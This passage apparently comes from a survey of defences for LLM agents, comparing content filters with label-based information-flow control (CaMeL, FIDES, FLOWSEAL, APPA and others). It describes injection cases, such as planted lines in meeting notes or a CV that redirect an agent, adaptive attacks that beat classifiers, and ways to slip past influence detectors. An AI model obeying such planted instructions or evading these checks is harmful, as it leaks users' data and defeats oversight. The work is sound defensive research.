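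*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion through cryptography. It used time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to seal but take a set amount of computation to open. A model with enough computing time can open a puzzle in a prompt and follow the instructions inside, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell that prompt from a harmless one. A slower filter would avoid the problem, but Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be made safe.

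Their theorem about outputs holds even when the filter has more time than the model. They show that for every model there is another with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This result also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved.

Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their main proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones in the past. They cite a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts that people had considered a theoretical edge case until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. Their theorems rule out a filter that works for every possible model. Whether a good filter can work for the models companies run remains an empirical question.

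They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. A policy engine is also outside the model, but the theorem does not apply to it because it does not try to recognise harm. It can stop a secret document from leaving the company without assessing whether the text is dangerous. For the same reason, it would release an undetectably harmful answer if the labels allowed it.

McCann (2026) claims in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* that structural governance "strictly subsumes" content filtering. Structural governance here means a wrapper that checks permissions before every action with outside effects, such as a memory write or a tool call. A content filter is anything that changes the values those actions return. A run is safe if no outside action happens without prior permission. McCann gives a computer-checked proof that a wrapped program is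 safe whatever filters it contains, and that some filtered programs without the wrapper are unsafe.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows mostly from its definitions, which treat safety as a matter of permission. A filter that only edits returned values cannot refuse permission. The comparison excludes filters that stop a tool call before it runs, and the theorem does not show that the wrapper would catch an abusive or false message. McCann's checks also concern permissions and trust levels, and they do not track labels through data. A more useful result in the same work is that these permission rules always return an answer, as does any combination of them with "and", "or" and "not". This is possible because the rules do not depend on semantic questions, such as whether a program will ever finish.

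### Filters against attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have defeated many of the filters researchers have tested. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a fixed set of test attacks can be. It tested ten defences with five models, first against a benchmark's standard attacks and then against an automated attacker that could see only which attempts had succeeded. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a classifier built to detect planted instructions, stopped every standard attack, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time.

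Five of the ten defences kept the success rate of the standard attacks close to zero on that agent. Only Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make, did as well against the adaptive attacker. Progent can stop an action without recognising the attack behind it, as a flow-control system can, though it is not one itself. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so the contrast between defences is probably more informative than the absolute rates.

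The attacks succeeded much more often when the user let outside content determine the agent's actions, for instance by asking the agent to do whatever an email says. Restricting the agent's actions is also hardest in these tasks, because the user has not said which actions they want.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for a mix of filters, special prompts and specially trained models. On a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

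Some filters have done better. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. Its detection rate stayed high under attacks tailored to it, and rose in one test. However, the system's own developers ran those attacks, and an outsider might try something they did not think of. Garby and colleagues regard content inspection as an arms race in which every detector leads attackers to find a new way around it. Flow control avoids this particular problem because rewording a text does not change its label.

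### Showing the filter where the text came from

A filter does better if it can see the private records behind a text. Shim and colleagues built a system called FLOWSEAL around this idea. It protects a personal assistant that handles its owner's private data while dealing with outsiders who try to talk it into revealing some. The system works in four steps:

1. The owner, or software that reads existing sharing permissions, registers each sensitive record along with the people who may receive it.
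2. As the agent works, a tracker notes which protected records it has read and joins their labels for any text derived from them.
3. Ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares data. It lets through calls to approved recipients and blocks calls to banned ones.
4. If the recipient is unknown, a separate language model receives the full text of the relevant protected records and the proposed output. It returns one word, "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

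The checker does not see the conversation in which the outsider has been trying to manipulate the agent, although the outsider may still influence the draft. Because the checker has the records, it can notice a paraphrase or a revealing pattern of deletions. A pattern search would miss the paraphrase, and Shim and colleagues argue that numerical measures of text similarity are unreliable for short or rearranged outputs.

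FLOWSEAL was tested in 105 simulated scenarios, each run three times, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. In one, an agent knows a man's mental health diagnosis and his ex-wife tries to extract it. The person seeking the information might ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared page, ask it to correct a page that mixes true and false entries, or make the request in one channel and have the agent disclose the information in another. FLOWSEAL was compared with other defenses, including a prompt that tells the agent to follow strict consent rules and a firewall that uses a language model to judge only the agent's outputs.

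| Defence | Items leaked: shared page | Items leaked: clean-up | Items leaked: two channels | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rules in the prompt | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| Output-only firewall | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
| FLOWSEAL | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

The output-only firewall leaked far more than FLOWSEAL and blocked more harmless work. Without the records, it had to infer which texts were private, and it missed some private texts and flagged others that weren't private. A simpler consent prompt completed 75.9% of harmless tasks, slightly more than FLOWSEAL, but leaked 31.8% of items in the shared-page attack.

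The researchers also removed parts of FLOWSEAL to see which mattered. When they replaced the checker with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, leaks stayed low at 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the data owners ignored requests for consent. When they made the checker approve everything, the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks but leaked 24.9% of the items. On this test, strict flow control needed a content check to be both safe and helpful.

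In a smaller test on live Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack extracted 34.7% of items from an agent whose only defence was advice from a language-model judge, and none from one protected by FLOWSEAL. FLOWSEAL added about two cents to the cost of a simulated run and made it take 37% longer.

In a version of the test where the owner would agree to the disclosure if asked, FLOWSEAL delivered only 32.7% of the records, against 61% to 86% for the other defences tested, apparently because its agent asked for consent less often. The checker also sometimes missed paraphrases and blocked messages that only mentioned a record by name. Shim and colleagues suggest that an attacker might split a fact across several messages that each look harmless, but they did not test this. They also excluded prompt injection from their threat model and did not run Costa and colleagues' system. The results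 therefore show that provenance helps a content checker, but not how FLOWSEAL compares with other forms of flow control.

### What filters catch and labels miss

Labels don't indicate whether a text is true, decent or wise. When a trusted user asks for help writing a threatening letter, the request is trusted and the letter contains no secrets, so its labels give no reason to block it. A filter that checks the letter's content may still block it.

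| Failure | Output filter | Flow control |
|---|---|---|
| Private data goes to the wrong person | Catches it if the text looks private | Blocks it if the labels are right |
| A stranger's email triggers a payment | Catches it if something looks suspicious | Blocks it |
| A trusted user asks for harmful material | May catch it | Allows it |
| The agent sends abuse or a plain falsehood to a permitted reader | May catch it | Allows it |
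| A file labelled public contains a password | May catch it by its pattern | Allows it |

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives a harder case. An agent reviews a scientific paper that includes the claim that leading experts regard it as the best work in the field, and writes an overly favourable review. The user asked for a review of this paper, so the untrusted text was bound to influence the result. A flow rule can block all such reviews or let this one through. A filter might flag the claim, though praise is not always an attack.

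Knowing where a decision came from does not show that it was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, distinguishes evidence that influences a decision from evidence that supports it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Labels track influence, so someone still has to judge whether the evidence was sound.

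Filters are also easier to install. An operator can put a classifier in front of an existing agent without labelling documents or writing a policy for each tool. Filters often interfere less with useful work, too. Kolluri and colleagues cite reductions of up to 30% in the share of tasks that agents complete when strict flow rules replace defences such as classifiers and special prompts. But filters can also reduce useful work, especially when they have to guess what is private, as the output-only firewall did in Shim and colleagues' test.

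### Adding a filter or letting it overrule a label

Schneider proved that when several monitors watch the same program, together they enforce all their policies. A company can therefore run an output filter after the label check and require both to approve a call. Even a bad filter cannot let through a call that the label check rejects. The drawback is that a false alarm from either one blocks a legitimate call.

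*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a design that combines a proved limit on who may authorise actions with a separate content defence whose success can only be measured. The content defence stopped 94% of injected instructions in a fixed test and 87% when attackers adapted to it. The limit on authority held throughout, but the adaptive test included only 12 attempts to get past it, so confidence in it must rest mainly on the proof.

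FLOWSEAL combines the methods differently, by letting its checker approve messages that the label rule alone would block. This is a form of declassification, and it makes the checker part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. FLOWSEAL's confidentiality theorem explicitly excludes cases where the checker wrongly answers "SAFE".

Content analysis can also help to reconstruct labels. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines the records of an agent's run after it ends and uses similarities in wording and meaning to infer which sources reached which actions. On 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of those it reported were real. That is accurate enough to help an investigator find the source of a leak. It would be much less effective at blocking leaks, because it would miss about one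 flow in fifteen and an attacker could look for those.

A filter's authority should depend on how much harm its mistakes could do. A company might reasonably let a filter approve a meeting time that an agent worked out from a private calendar, since an occasional error would do little damage. For a patient's diagnosis or a payment, it would be wiser to let the filter refuse calls but never overrule a label.

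## How can an agent use untrusted or private data without being blocked afterwards?

In the simulations by Gregory and colleagues, agents had to read every result they used. A real agent can sometimes use a result without reading it, by simply passing it on.

Some researchers therefore keep restricted data away from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, so that its context label stays low. Others let the planner read everything and try to work out which labels its output really needs.

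### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant into two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees text that a stranger might have written. The other, the quarantined model, reads that text and has no tools. Willison assumed that an attacker might take over the quarantined model at any moment.

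The controller passes data between the two by name. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

1. The planner requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The planner asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

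An instruction hidden in the email reaches only a model that cannot act on it. The planner's context stays trusted because nothing from the email has entered it.

Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the planner. Willison also describes a related pattern that uses such fixed answers to find the month's invoices. A separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only yes or no, and the system sends the files marked "yes" to the accounting department. A hostile file can be wrongly included, but it cannot change the answer for any other file.

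Willison called the dual-model solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection. It also doesn't protect the user from manipulation, since a poisoned summary could persuade them to paste encoded private data into an attacker's website.

### CaMeL: a program whose variables carry labels

The pattern has another gap, which Google DeepMind researchers pointed out when they introduced CaMeL. Willison (2025) relays their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner chooses the right steps without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in them, and a line planted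 there can make it return an attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes this gap by labelling the values as well as isolating the planner. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. For Bob's document, it might look like this:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
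title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("Where should it go?", notes)
document = fetch(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains that the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Because `address` comes from `notes`, it inherits the notes' sources. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function checks the call, its arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

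A policy for `send_email` might require a trusted recipient. If the user already trusts the address in the notes, the email goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the user. The attacker might instead leave Bob's address alone and change the document's title so that the program fetches a salary file. A policy can block that email by checking whether Bob is on the file's list of permitted readers.

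The planner sees only the user's request, so a company can run a powerful planner on an outside provider's servers without showing the provider its files. A smaller quarantined model on the user's own machine may be enough to read those files, because reading a document takes less skill than writing a program.

Software can also check a written program for problems before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert each CaMeL program into a map of every path it might take, then check the map against rules about the order of steps. In one of their examples, a security team requires an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a path skips the approval, the checker returns that path to the planner, which can repair the program before any step runs. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. Checks that depend on actual values, such as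 who may read a particular file, must still wait until the program runs.

The drawback is that the planner must write the program before it receives any data. It can include branches for foreseeable cases, but it cannot read an unexpected email and revise the plan.

### FIDES: hiding only what would raise the label

Costa and colleagues kept the ordinary agent loop, so that their planner can choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. Their system, FIDES, hides a tool result only if showing it would raise the context label. Let ℓ be the label of a piece of the result, and C the context label. FIDES shows the piece if

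ℓ ⊑ C

and otherwise stores it in a variable with its label and shows the planner the variable's name. The context label doesn't change in either case.

FIDES applies this test to each part of a structured result. Suppose the context is trusted and the mailbox tool returns three emails with trusted timestamps but untrusted subjects and bodies. The planner receives the timestamps, along with six variable names in place of the subjects and bodies. If the context is already untrusted, FIDES shows the planner the full emails, provided they are no more confidential than the context, because hiding them would protect nothing. Costa and colleagues argue that this is as secure as hiding every result and gives the planner more information.

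When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, FIDES replaces the variable's name with the stored data, which keeps its own label. The decision to send a message can then be trusted while the message body is untrusted. A policy that requires only the recipient to be trusted can therefore allow a message that would be blocked if every argument had to be trusted. In the basic loop, the two policies have the same effect.

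The planner has two ways to use hidden data:

- `inspect` puts a variable's contents into the conversation and raises the context label accordingly.
- `query_llm` asks a quarantined model a question about one or more variables. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, labelled with the join of the context label and the labels of those variables.

With `query_llm`, the planner can also fix the type of the answer in advance, for example as yes or no. FIDES enforces the type by constrained decoding, in which the software running the model allows only output that fits a given format. It then adds the type to the label. Types have an order of their own, according to how much information they can carry:

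yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

An untrusted yes/no answer and an untrusted paragraph therefore have different labels, and a policy can treat them differently.

### Three tasks with the same emails

Costa and colleagues use three requests to show what each of these tools adds. All three start with the three most recent emails in a mailbox, any of which may come from an attacker:

- **Forward:** send the emails to a colleague as a chat message.
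- **Summarise:** send the colleague a summary of them.
- **Schedule:** check whether any of them asks for a meeting, and if so, create the calendar event.

The policy is that the model must choose each tool call from trusted inputs alone, although the arguments may contain untrusted data.

| Task | Planner reads the emails | Variables only | Variables and quarantined model | Planner also sees a yes/no answer |
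|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Breaks the policy | Works | Works | Not needed |
| Summarise | Breaks the policy | Breaks the policy, because the planner must inspect the emails | Works | Not needed |
| Schedule | Breaks the policy | Breaks the policy, because the planner must inspect the emails | Cannot decide whether to create the event | Works if the policy allows for the answer's type |

The planner can forward emails without reading them. It fetches the emails, receives a variable name and passes that name to the messaging tool. To send a summary, the planner can have the quarantined model read the emails and write the summary, then send the variable that holds it. Instructions in an email can still corrupt the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model leave it empty. A company could prevent that by also requiring the tool's arguments to be trusted, but then the agent could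 not send the summary at all.

Costa and colleagues call these two tasks data independent, because one plan works whatever the emails say. More formally, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the stored data is d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅

Scheduling is data dependent. If an email asks for a meeting, the agent must create an event; if none does, it must not. No single sequence of actions is right for both mailboxes, so some information from the emails has to affect what the agent does next. FIDES reduces it to a yes or no:

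1. The planner fetches the emails, which FIDES stores in a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, with the answer limited to yes or no.
3. It inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into a fixed structure.
5. It passes that structure to the calendar tool without reading it.

The planner has read something an attacker could have influenced, so step 5 strictly breaks the policy. Costa and colleagues propose relaxing the policy for yes/no answers, since these are unlikely to carry an injected instruction. An attacker can still make the agent create an unwanted event or fail to create a wanted one. The participants in step 4 also come from the email, so an attacker might add a name to the invitation unless the calendar tool checks the participants. But the attacker cannot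 get the planner to search for passwords or delete files, because a yes/no answer is too short to contain such an instruction.

CaMeL's planner could write an "if" into its program, so that the interpreter creates the event only when the answer is yes. The planner would never see the answer, but the email would still determine what happened. *SPA* (2026), another design in which the planner writes its plan first, handles this with a label for the current position in the plan. If a step uses the values x₁ to xₙ, its label is

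pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

where λ(x) is the label of x, and pc, short for "program counter", carries the label of any condition that led to this step. When an untrusted email decides the "if", pc is untrusted inside that branch. The calendar call is then untrusted even if every detail of the event came from the user. Unlike FIDES, SPA gives the quarantined model's answer the full label of everything that went into it, with no allowance for a short answer. It also checks whatever it displays to the user and leaves out only the items that fail.

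Rearranging the models can't make the scheduling task fully trusted, so someone has to decide to let a stranger's email cause a calendar event.

How often the problem comes up depends on the work. Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, which simulates four settings:

| Setting | One plan works, no reading needed | One plan works with a quarantined model | Plan depends on the data |
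|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. A yes/no answer doesn't help with these tasks, because the user has let the file's contents determine which action to take. FIDES blocks such payments by design.

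Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they tested because they found it unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the yes/no method works in practice.

Hiding data can also mislead the planner. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES gave the planner the amounts and dates but hid the untrusted subject line of each transaction. The planner classified a transaction as suspicious because it was large and changed the password without checking the subject. The benchmark counted this as a success, and it broke no policy, but the planner might have changed the password unnecessarily for a user with one large, ordinary payment.

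### APPA: temporary branches

A quarantined model can answer a question about a document, but it cannot follow a link or run a search. In APPA, the policy engine design by Kravchenko and colleagues, the agent instead creates a temporary copy of itself, called a child branch, to do the reading. The child starts with the conversation so far and the parent's context label. As the child reads, its label rises while the parent's stays the same.

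The child has to inherit the parent's label because it also inherits the parent's conversation. If the parent had read a confidential file and the child started with a public label, the child could send the file's contents anywhere.

A branch can end in three ways. If the parent abandons it, the parent's label stays exactly as it was. If the child returns an ordinary value v, the parent's label P becomes

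P ⊔ label(v)

(The paper orders labels in the opposite direction, so it calls this operation a meet, but the result is the same.) The last option is a value with a fixed shape. The parent specifies the shape when it creates the branch, before the child has read anything untrusted, and the policy engine checks the value against that shape. The shape may include yes/no answers, whole numbers within limits, choices from a fixed list, and lists or records of limited size built from these. It may not include free text or numbers without limits.

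Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a support agent that has to read a public issue tracker and then update a company database. If the agent read the tracker directly, its context would become untrusted and the policy engine would block the update. Instead, a child agent reads the page and returns a ticket number, a severity level and the name of the affected component. The system discards the child's conversation, including any injected instructions, and the parent agent continues with a trusted context.

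The check covers only the shape of the answer, so a hostile page can still make the child report a trivial fault as critical. APPA therefore treats a value with the right shape as untrusted unless the company has explicitly decided to trust it, and the parent's context stays trusted only because of that decision. Likewise, a number from a secret document stays secret, however short it is, until someone permits its release.

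Abandoning a branch also doesn't undo what the child has already done, such as sending an email. APPA records these actions in a log shared by all branches, so the parent cannot reuse a one-time permission that a child has used.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) obtained similar branches from software that predates AI agents. LIO, a library for the programming language Haskell, can run part of a program in isolation, let that part's label rise, and return the result in a sealed container. If that part is a sub-agent, it can read untrusted text and keep using tools, because LIO checks its label before each call. For example, the sub-agent could look up background information and draft a message. The main agent then passes the sealed draft to the messaging tool, which checks the label on the draft's contents against the recipient. Zhou and colleagues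 describe the dual-model pattern as a special case in which the sub-agent has no tools.

They also contrast their system with CaMeL, whose planner commits to a program before reading anything. In their system, an agent can look at one search result, decide that the search terms were poor and try again, but it then carries that result's label.

### Dropping the labels of inputs that had no effect

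All these designs assume that whatever a model reads may affect everything it writes. Kravchenko and colleagues keep that assumption but note that a sound method for finding which inputs affected an output could give their policy engine less restrictive labels. A sound method never drops a label the output needs.

The method that Costa and colleagues mention comes from a 2024 paper by Siddiqui and colleagues. It regenerates a response from only the messages that influenced it, which is safer than just deleting labels from the original response. If the method wrongly discards a message, the model writes the new response without seeing that message, so the response may be worse but cannot copy anything from it. A small leak could remain because the system's choice to keep or discard a confidential message may depend on what the message says, and an observer might learn something from that choice.

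*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original response and removes labels from it. The paper studies programs that insert values, such as a search query or a document, into a prompt template. In a sample from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, 12–14% of the inserted values had no visible effect on the model's output. Even a perfect method would therefore leave most labels in place on model calls like these.

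Xu and colleagues show why the obvious tests for influence can miss an input that mattered:

- **Remove the input and see whether the output changes.** This fails if the same information appears twice. Removing either copy changes nothing, because the model still has the other.
- **Change the input slightly and measure the effect on the output's probability.** This measure contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word it chose. If p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so an input that made the model almost certain appears to have hardly any influence. For one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the model left less than 1% of the probability to other words.
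- **Look at the model's attention**, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier words. Information moves between positions in a standard language model only through attention, so an input that received none could not have affected the output, at least for small changes. In practice every input receives a little, and a faint trace of attention can decide the output. A model may also attend strongly to something it doesn't use, such as a punctuation mark that separates two parts of the prompt.

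Sightline learns from labelled examples which attention patterns accompany real use of the data. It then sets a threshold to keep the share of real influences it misses below a chosen limit. With a limit of 1%, it missed about 1% and removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past a rule against untrusted actions.

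The 1% limit is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker can deliberately choose unusual texts. Someone who can run the same model could search for an instruction that changes the output while attracting little measurable attention, and the 1% limit does not protect against that. Sightline seems better suited to reducing labels where mistakes are the main worry than to guarding a payment.

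### Labels that measure influence

A label could also record how strongly an input affected the output. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) treats a model call as a channel whose capacity is zero when the output is the same whatever the input, and full when the output reproduces the input. A summary falls in between. The paper also separates prose from output that a computer will execute, because the same amount of influence can do far more damage in a command than in prose.

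Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, calculate such a measure in bits. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers. GIF asks how far small changes to the numbers for one passage would move the probabilities of the model's next word. It approximates the model near the actual prompt as a noisy channel with capacity

½ log₂ det(I + τAAᵀ)

Here A describes how strongly the changes affect the output, τ sets their size, and I is the identity matrix. If the passage has no effect, A is zero and the result is 0 bits. When A is a single number a, the formula becomes ½ log₂(1 + τa²), which gives 1 bit when τa² is 3 and 2 bits when it is 15.

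In the paper's example, an agent screens applicants for a job that requires five years of experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript, but their CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. An ordinary label would mark every recommendation as untrusted, since every applicant writes their own CV, whereas these scores can be used to identify the one that the hidden instruction influenced more than the employer's criteria did.

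The number of bits does not measure how much of the CV the recommendation reveals, because it depends on the chosen size of the changes. Štorek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that GIF does not underestimate influence, but the proof covers only very small changes around one fixed prompt. A security rule also has to cover what would have happened with a completely different CV. Xu and colleagues' objection applies here too. If a CV makes the model almost certain to reject someone, small changes hardly affect the probabilities, so GIF's score can be close to zero even though the CV determined the outcome.

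NeuroTaint, the after-the-fact auditor from *Ghost in the Agent*, needs no access to the model's internals. It gives each link between a source and an action a confidence score from 0 to 1, and looks for evidence in stages:

1. It adds a unique marker to text as the agent receives it and checks whether the marker turns up in a later tool call.
2. It looks for long stretches of shared wording.
3. It compares meanings, using a small model that places similar sentences close together, first for the whole document and then for each part of it.
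4. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if something neutral had replaced the source.

The last stage can detect when an email changes which tool the agent uses, even if none of the email's words appear in the call. NeuroTaint also saves its records between sessions, so it can connect a report written today with a document the agent stored last week.

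It missed 13 flows in 400 test scenarios. In ten of them, the agent had paraphrased the text repeatedly or recalled it from memory, and too little of the original remained to detect. In the other three, the source had changed the agent's decision but left no clear trace in the wording. Most of its 16 false alarms came from outputs that were on the same subject as the source or contained facts the model already knew.

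The final stage also replaces only one source at a time, so if two emails carry the same hostile instruction, replacing either may appear to make no difference, and NeuroTaint could clear both. The confidence score at that stage is the judging model's own rating of its answer. Nobody has calibrated it, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the judge is right nine times out of ten.

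## Who may make an exception to a flow rule, and how?

Better tracking can remove unnecessary labels from a text, but it doesn't help when the label is correct and the user still wants the agent to act. A finance manager may want an agent to send an outside auditor a summary of a confidential forecast, although the auditor is not on the forecast's list of readers. Another user may want an agent to carry out the instructions in a supplier's email, although a rule forbids following untrusted instructions.

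The auditor's summary needs declassification, which means deliberately letting confidential data reach readers its label excludes. The supplier's email needs endorsement, which means deliberately marking untrusted data as trusted.

### What, who, where and when

Some programs can't do their job without revealing something secret. A program that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries reveals a fact about them. A password checker reveals, after each wrong guess, that the password is something else. Strict noninterference forbids both, because it allows no public output to depend on a secret. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, surveyed the ways researchers had defined an acceptable release and sorted them by four questions:

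- **What may the system release?** A policy might allow the average salary but no individual one.
- **Who controls the release?** It might be the data's owner, whose name the label records.
- **Where may the release happen?** All released data might have to pass through one component that the company has checked.
- **When may it happen?** A seller might release a software key only after confirming payment.

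Computer scientists can make the "what" exact. Let D and D′ be two possible salary databases, and out(D) everything the public sees when the program runs on D. The program reveals nothing beyond the average if

average(D) = average(D′) implies out(D) = out(D′)

A summary has no such formula, so if the manager lets an agent summarise the forecast for the auditor, the text may contain facts the manager never meant to share, and a label check will not detect them.

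A policy that answers only one of these questions can leave a gap. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop whose policy lets it reveal at most four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase but doesn't specify who picks the digits. An attacker who can pick them can get all sixteen in four purchases by asking for four different digits each time.

The same questions apply to endorsement. A company might endorse only the invoice number in an email, and only after software has verified the sender's digital signature. The signature shows who sent the email and that nobody has altered it since, but the sender may still have pasted in a stranger's text.

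### Keeping attackers out of the decision

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition on who controls a release: an attacker must not be able to cause it or change what it contains. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a program much like this one:

```
if approved then public := declassify(secret)
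```

An attacker who can change `approved` controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can copy some other confidential value into `secret` controls what it releases. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can do neither. Myers and colleagues enforce this by checking the program before it runs. The program may declassify only trusted data, and untrusted data may not influence whether the program reaches the point of declassification.

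Their formal definition compares an attacker who merely watches with one who interferes. Let M₁ and M₂ be two starting states that differ only in their secrets, and c[a] the program running with the attacker's actions a. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the program is robust if, for all attacks a and a′,

c[a] looks the same from M₁ and M₂ implies c[a′] looks the same from M₁ and M₂

If an attacker cannot tell two secrets apart by watching the program, they cannot do so by interfering with it either. A company then only has to check that the program releases the right information when nobody is attacking it.

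*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a command-line shell that tracks labels. It identifies the either-condition rule as robust declassification, because the rule lets data go beyond its reader set only when no stranger's text has influenced the decision.

But this holds only if the policy also covers the data being sent. Suppose the user had typed in the address in the example of Bob's document. The decision and the recipient are both trusted, but an attacker who edits the meeting notes can still swap in a salary file. If the policy requires only a trusted decision and a trusted recipient, the attacker has chosen what the agent releases, which Myers and colleagues' condition forbids. A safer policy would also require the attachment to be trusted whenever Bob is not one of its permitted readers.

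A robust release can also be unwise. A program that publishes everyone's salary each night is robust if no attacker can influence it. An agent that sends a review to the wrong Maria without outside prompting is robust too.

The condition is too strict for other programs. A password checker fails it because an outsider's guess determines which fact the checker reveals. Myers and colleagues therefore add an endorsement operation and a weaker property, qualified robustness, which allows endorsed data to influence a release. Endorsement can thus lead to declassification as a side effect, which also matters for agents.

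### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES, the system that hides untrusted tool results in variables. In their example, a user asks the agent to complete a ten-item to-do list in a harmless but untrusted email, and each item requires a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email before reading it into its context. If the user agrees, the context stays trusted and all ten calls run without further approval.

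Endorsement saves effort only if consequential actions follow, so Prudentia gives its planner the context label and the policy for each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner is meant to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make next. If none of those calls needs a trusted context, it can open the variable without asking for approval. In one test, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from a recent email. The agent read the untrusted text and answered without any approvals because it only had to show the user the results.

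An endorsement is risky because it covers the whole email, so the user approves everything the email might cause the agent to do before seeing any of it. Suppose the list has an eleventh item, in tiny print, telling the agent to send the user's contracts to an outside address. If the user were approving calls one at a time, a separate prompt would show this call and the address. After an endorsement, the agent makes the call without a prompt.

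Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out an equivalent shortcut for confidential data. They argue that whether someone may share a private file depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each call. But Prudentia also uses the either-condition rule for tools that send data, so a trusted context is enough to send the contracts to someone who isn't allowed to read them. Endorsing the email keeps the context trusted, and therefore also works as a broad declassification.

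Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents in which endorsement is an explicit operation, partly so that reviewers can find each exception. They prove that endorsing a value's integrity leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact. A company would lose much of that benefit if it treated trust as sufficient reason to release a secret.

### APPA: permission for one exact call

In APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues tie each exception to a single call. When a call fails its check, the policy engine reports which kinds of exception could allow it. One of these is a ruling, which works as follows:

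1. The policy engine fixes the exact call, including the tool and every argument.
2. An authority, which may be a person or a piece of software, decides whether that call may run.
3. The engine checks that the decision falls within the authority's mandate. A mandate is a limit set in advance, such as the recipients for whom this authority may grant exceptions.
4. The engine records the ruling and sends the call in one step, which uses up the ruling.

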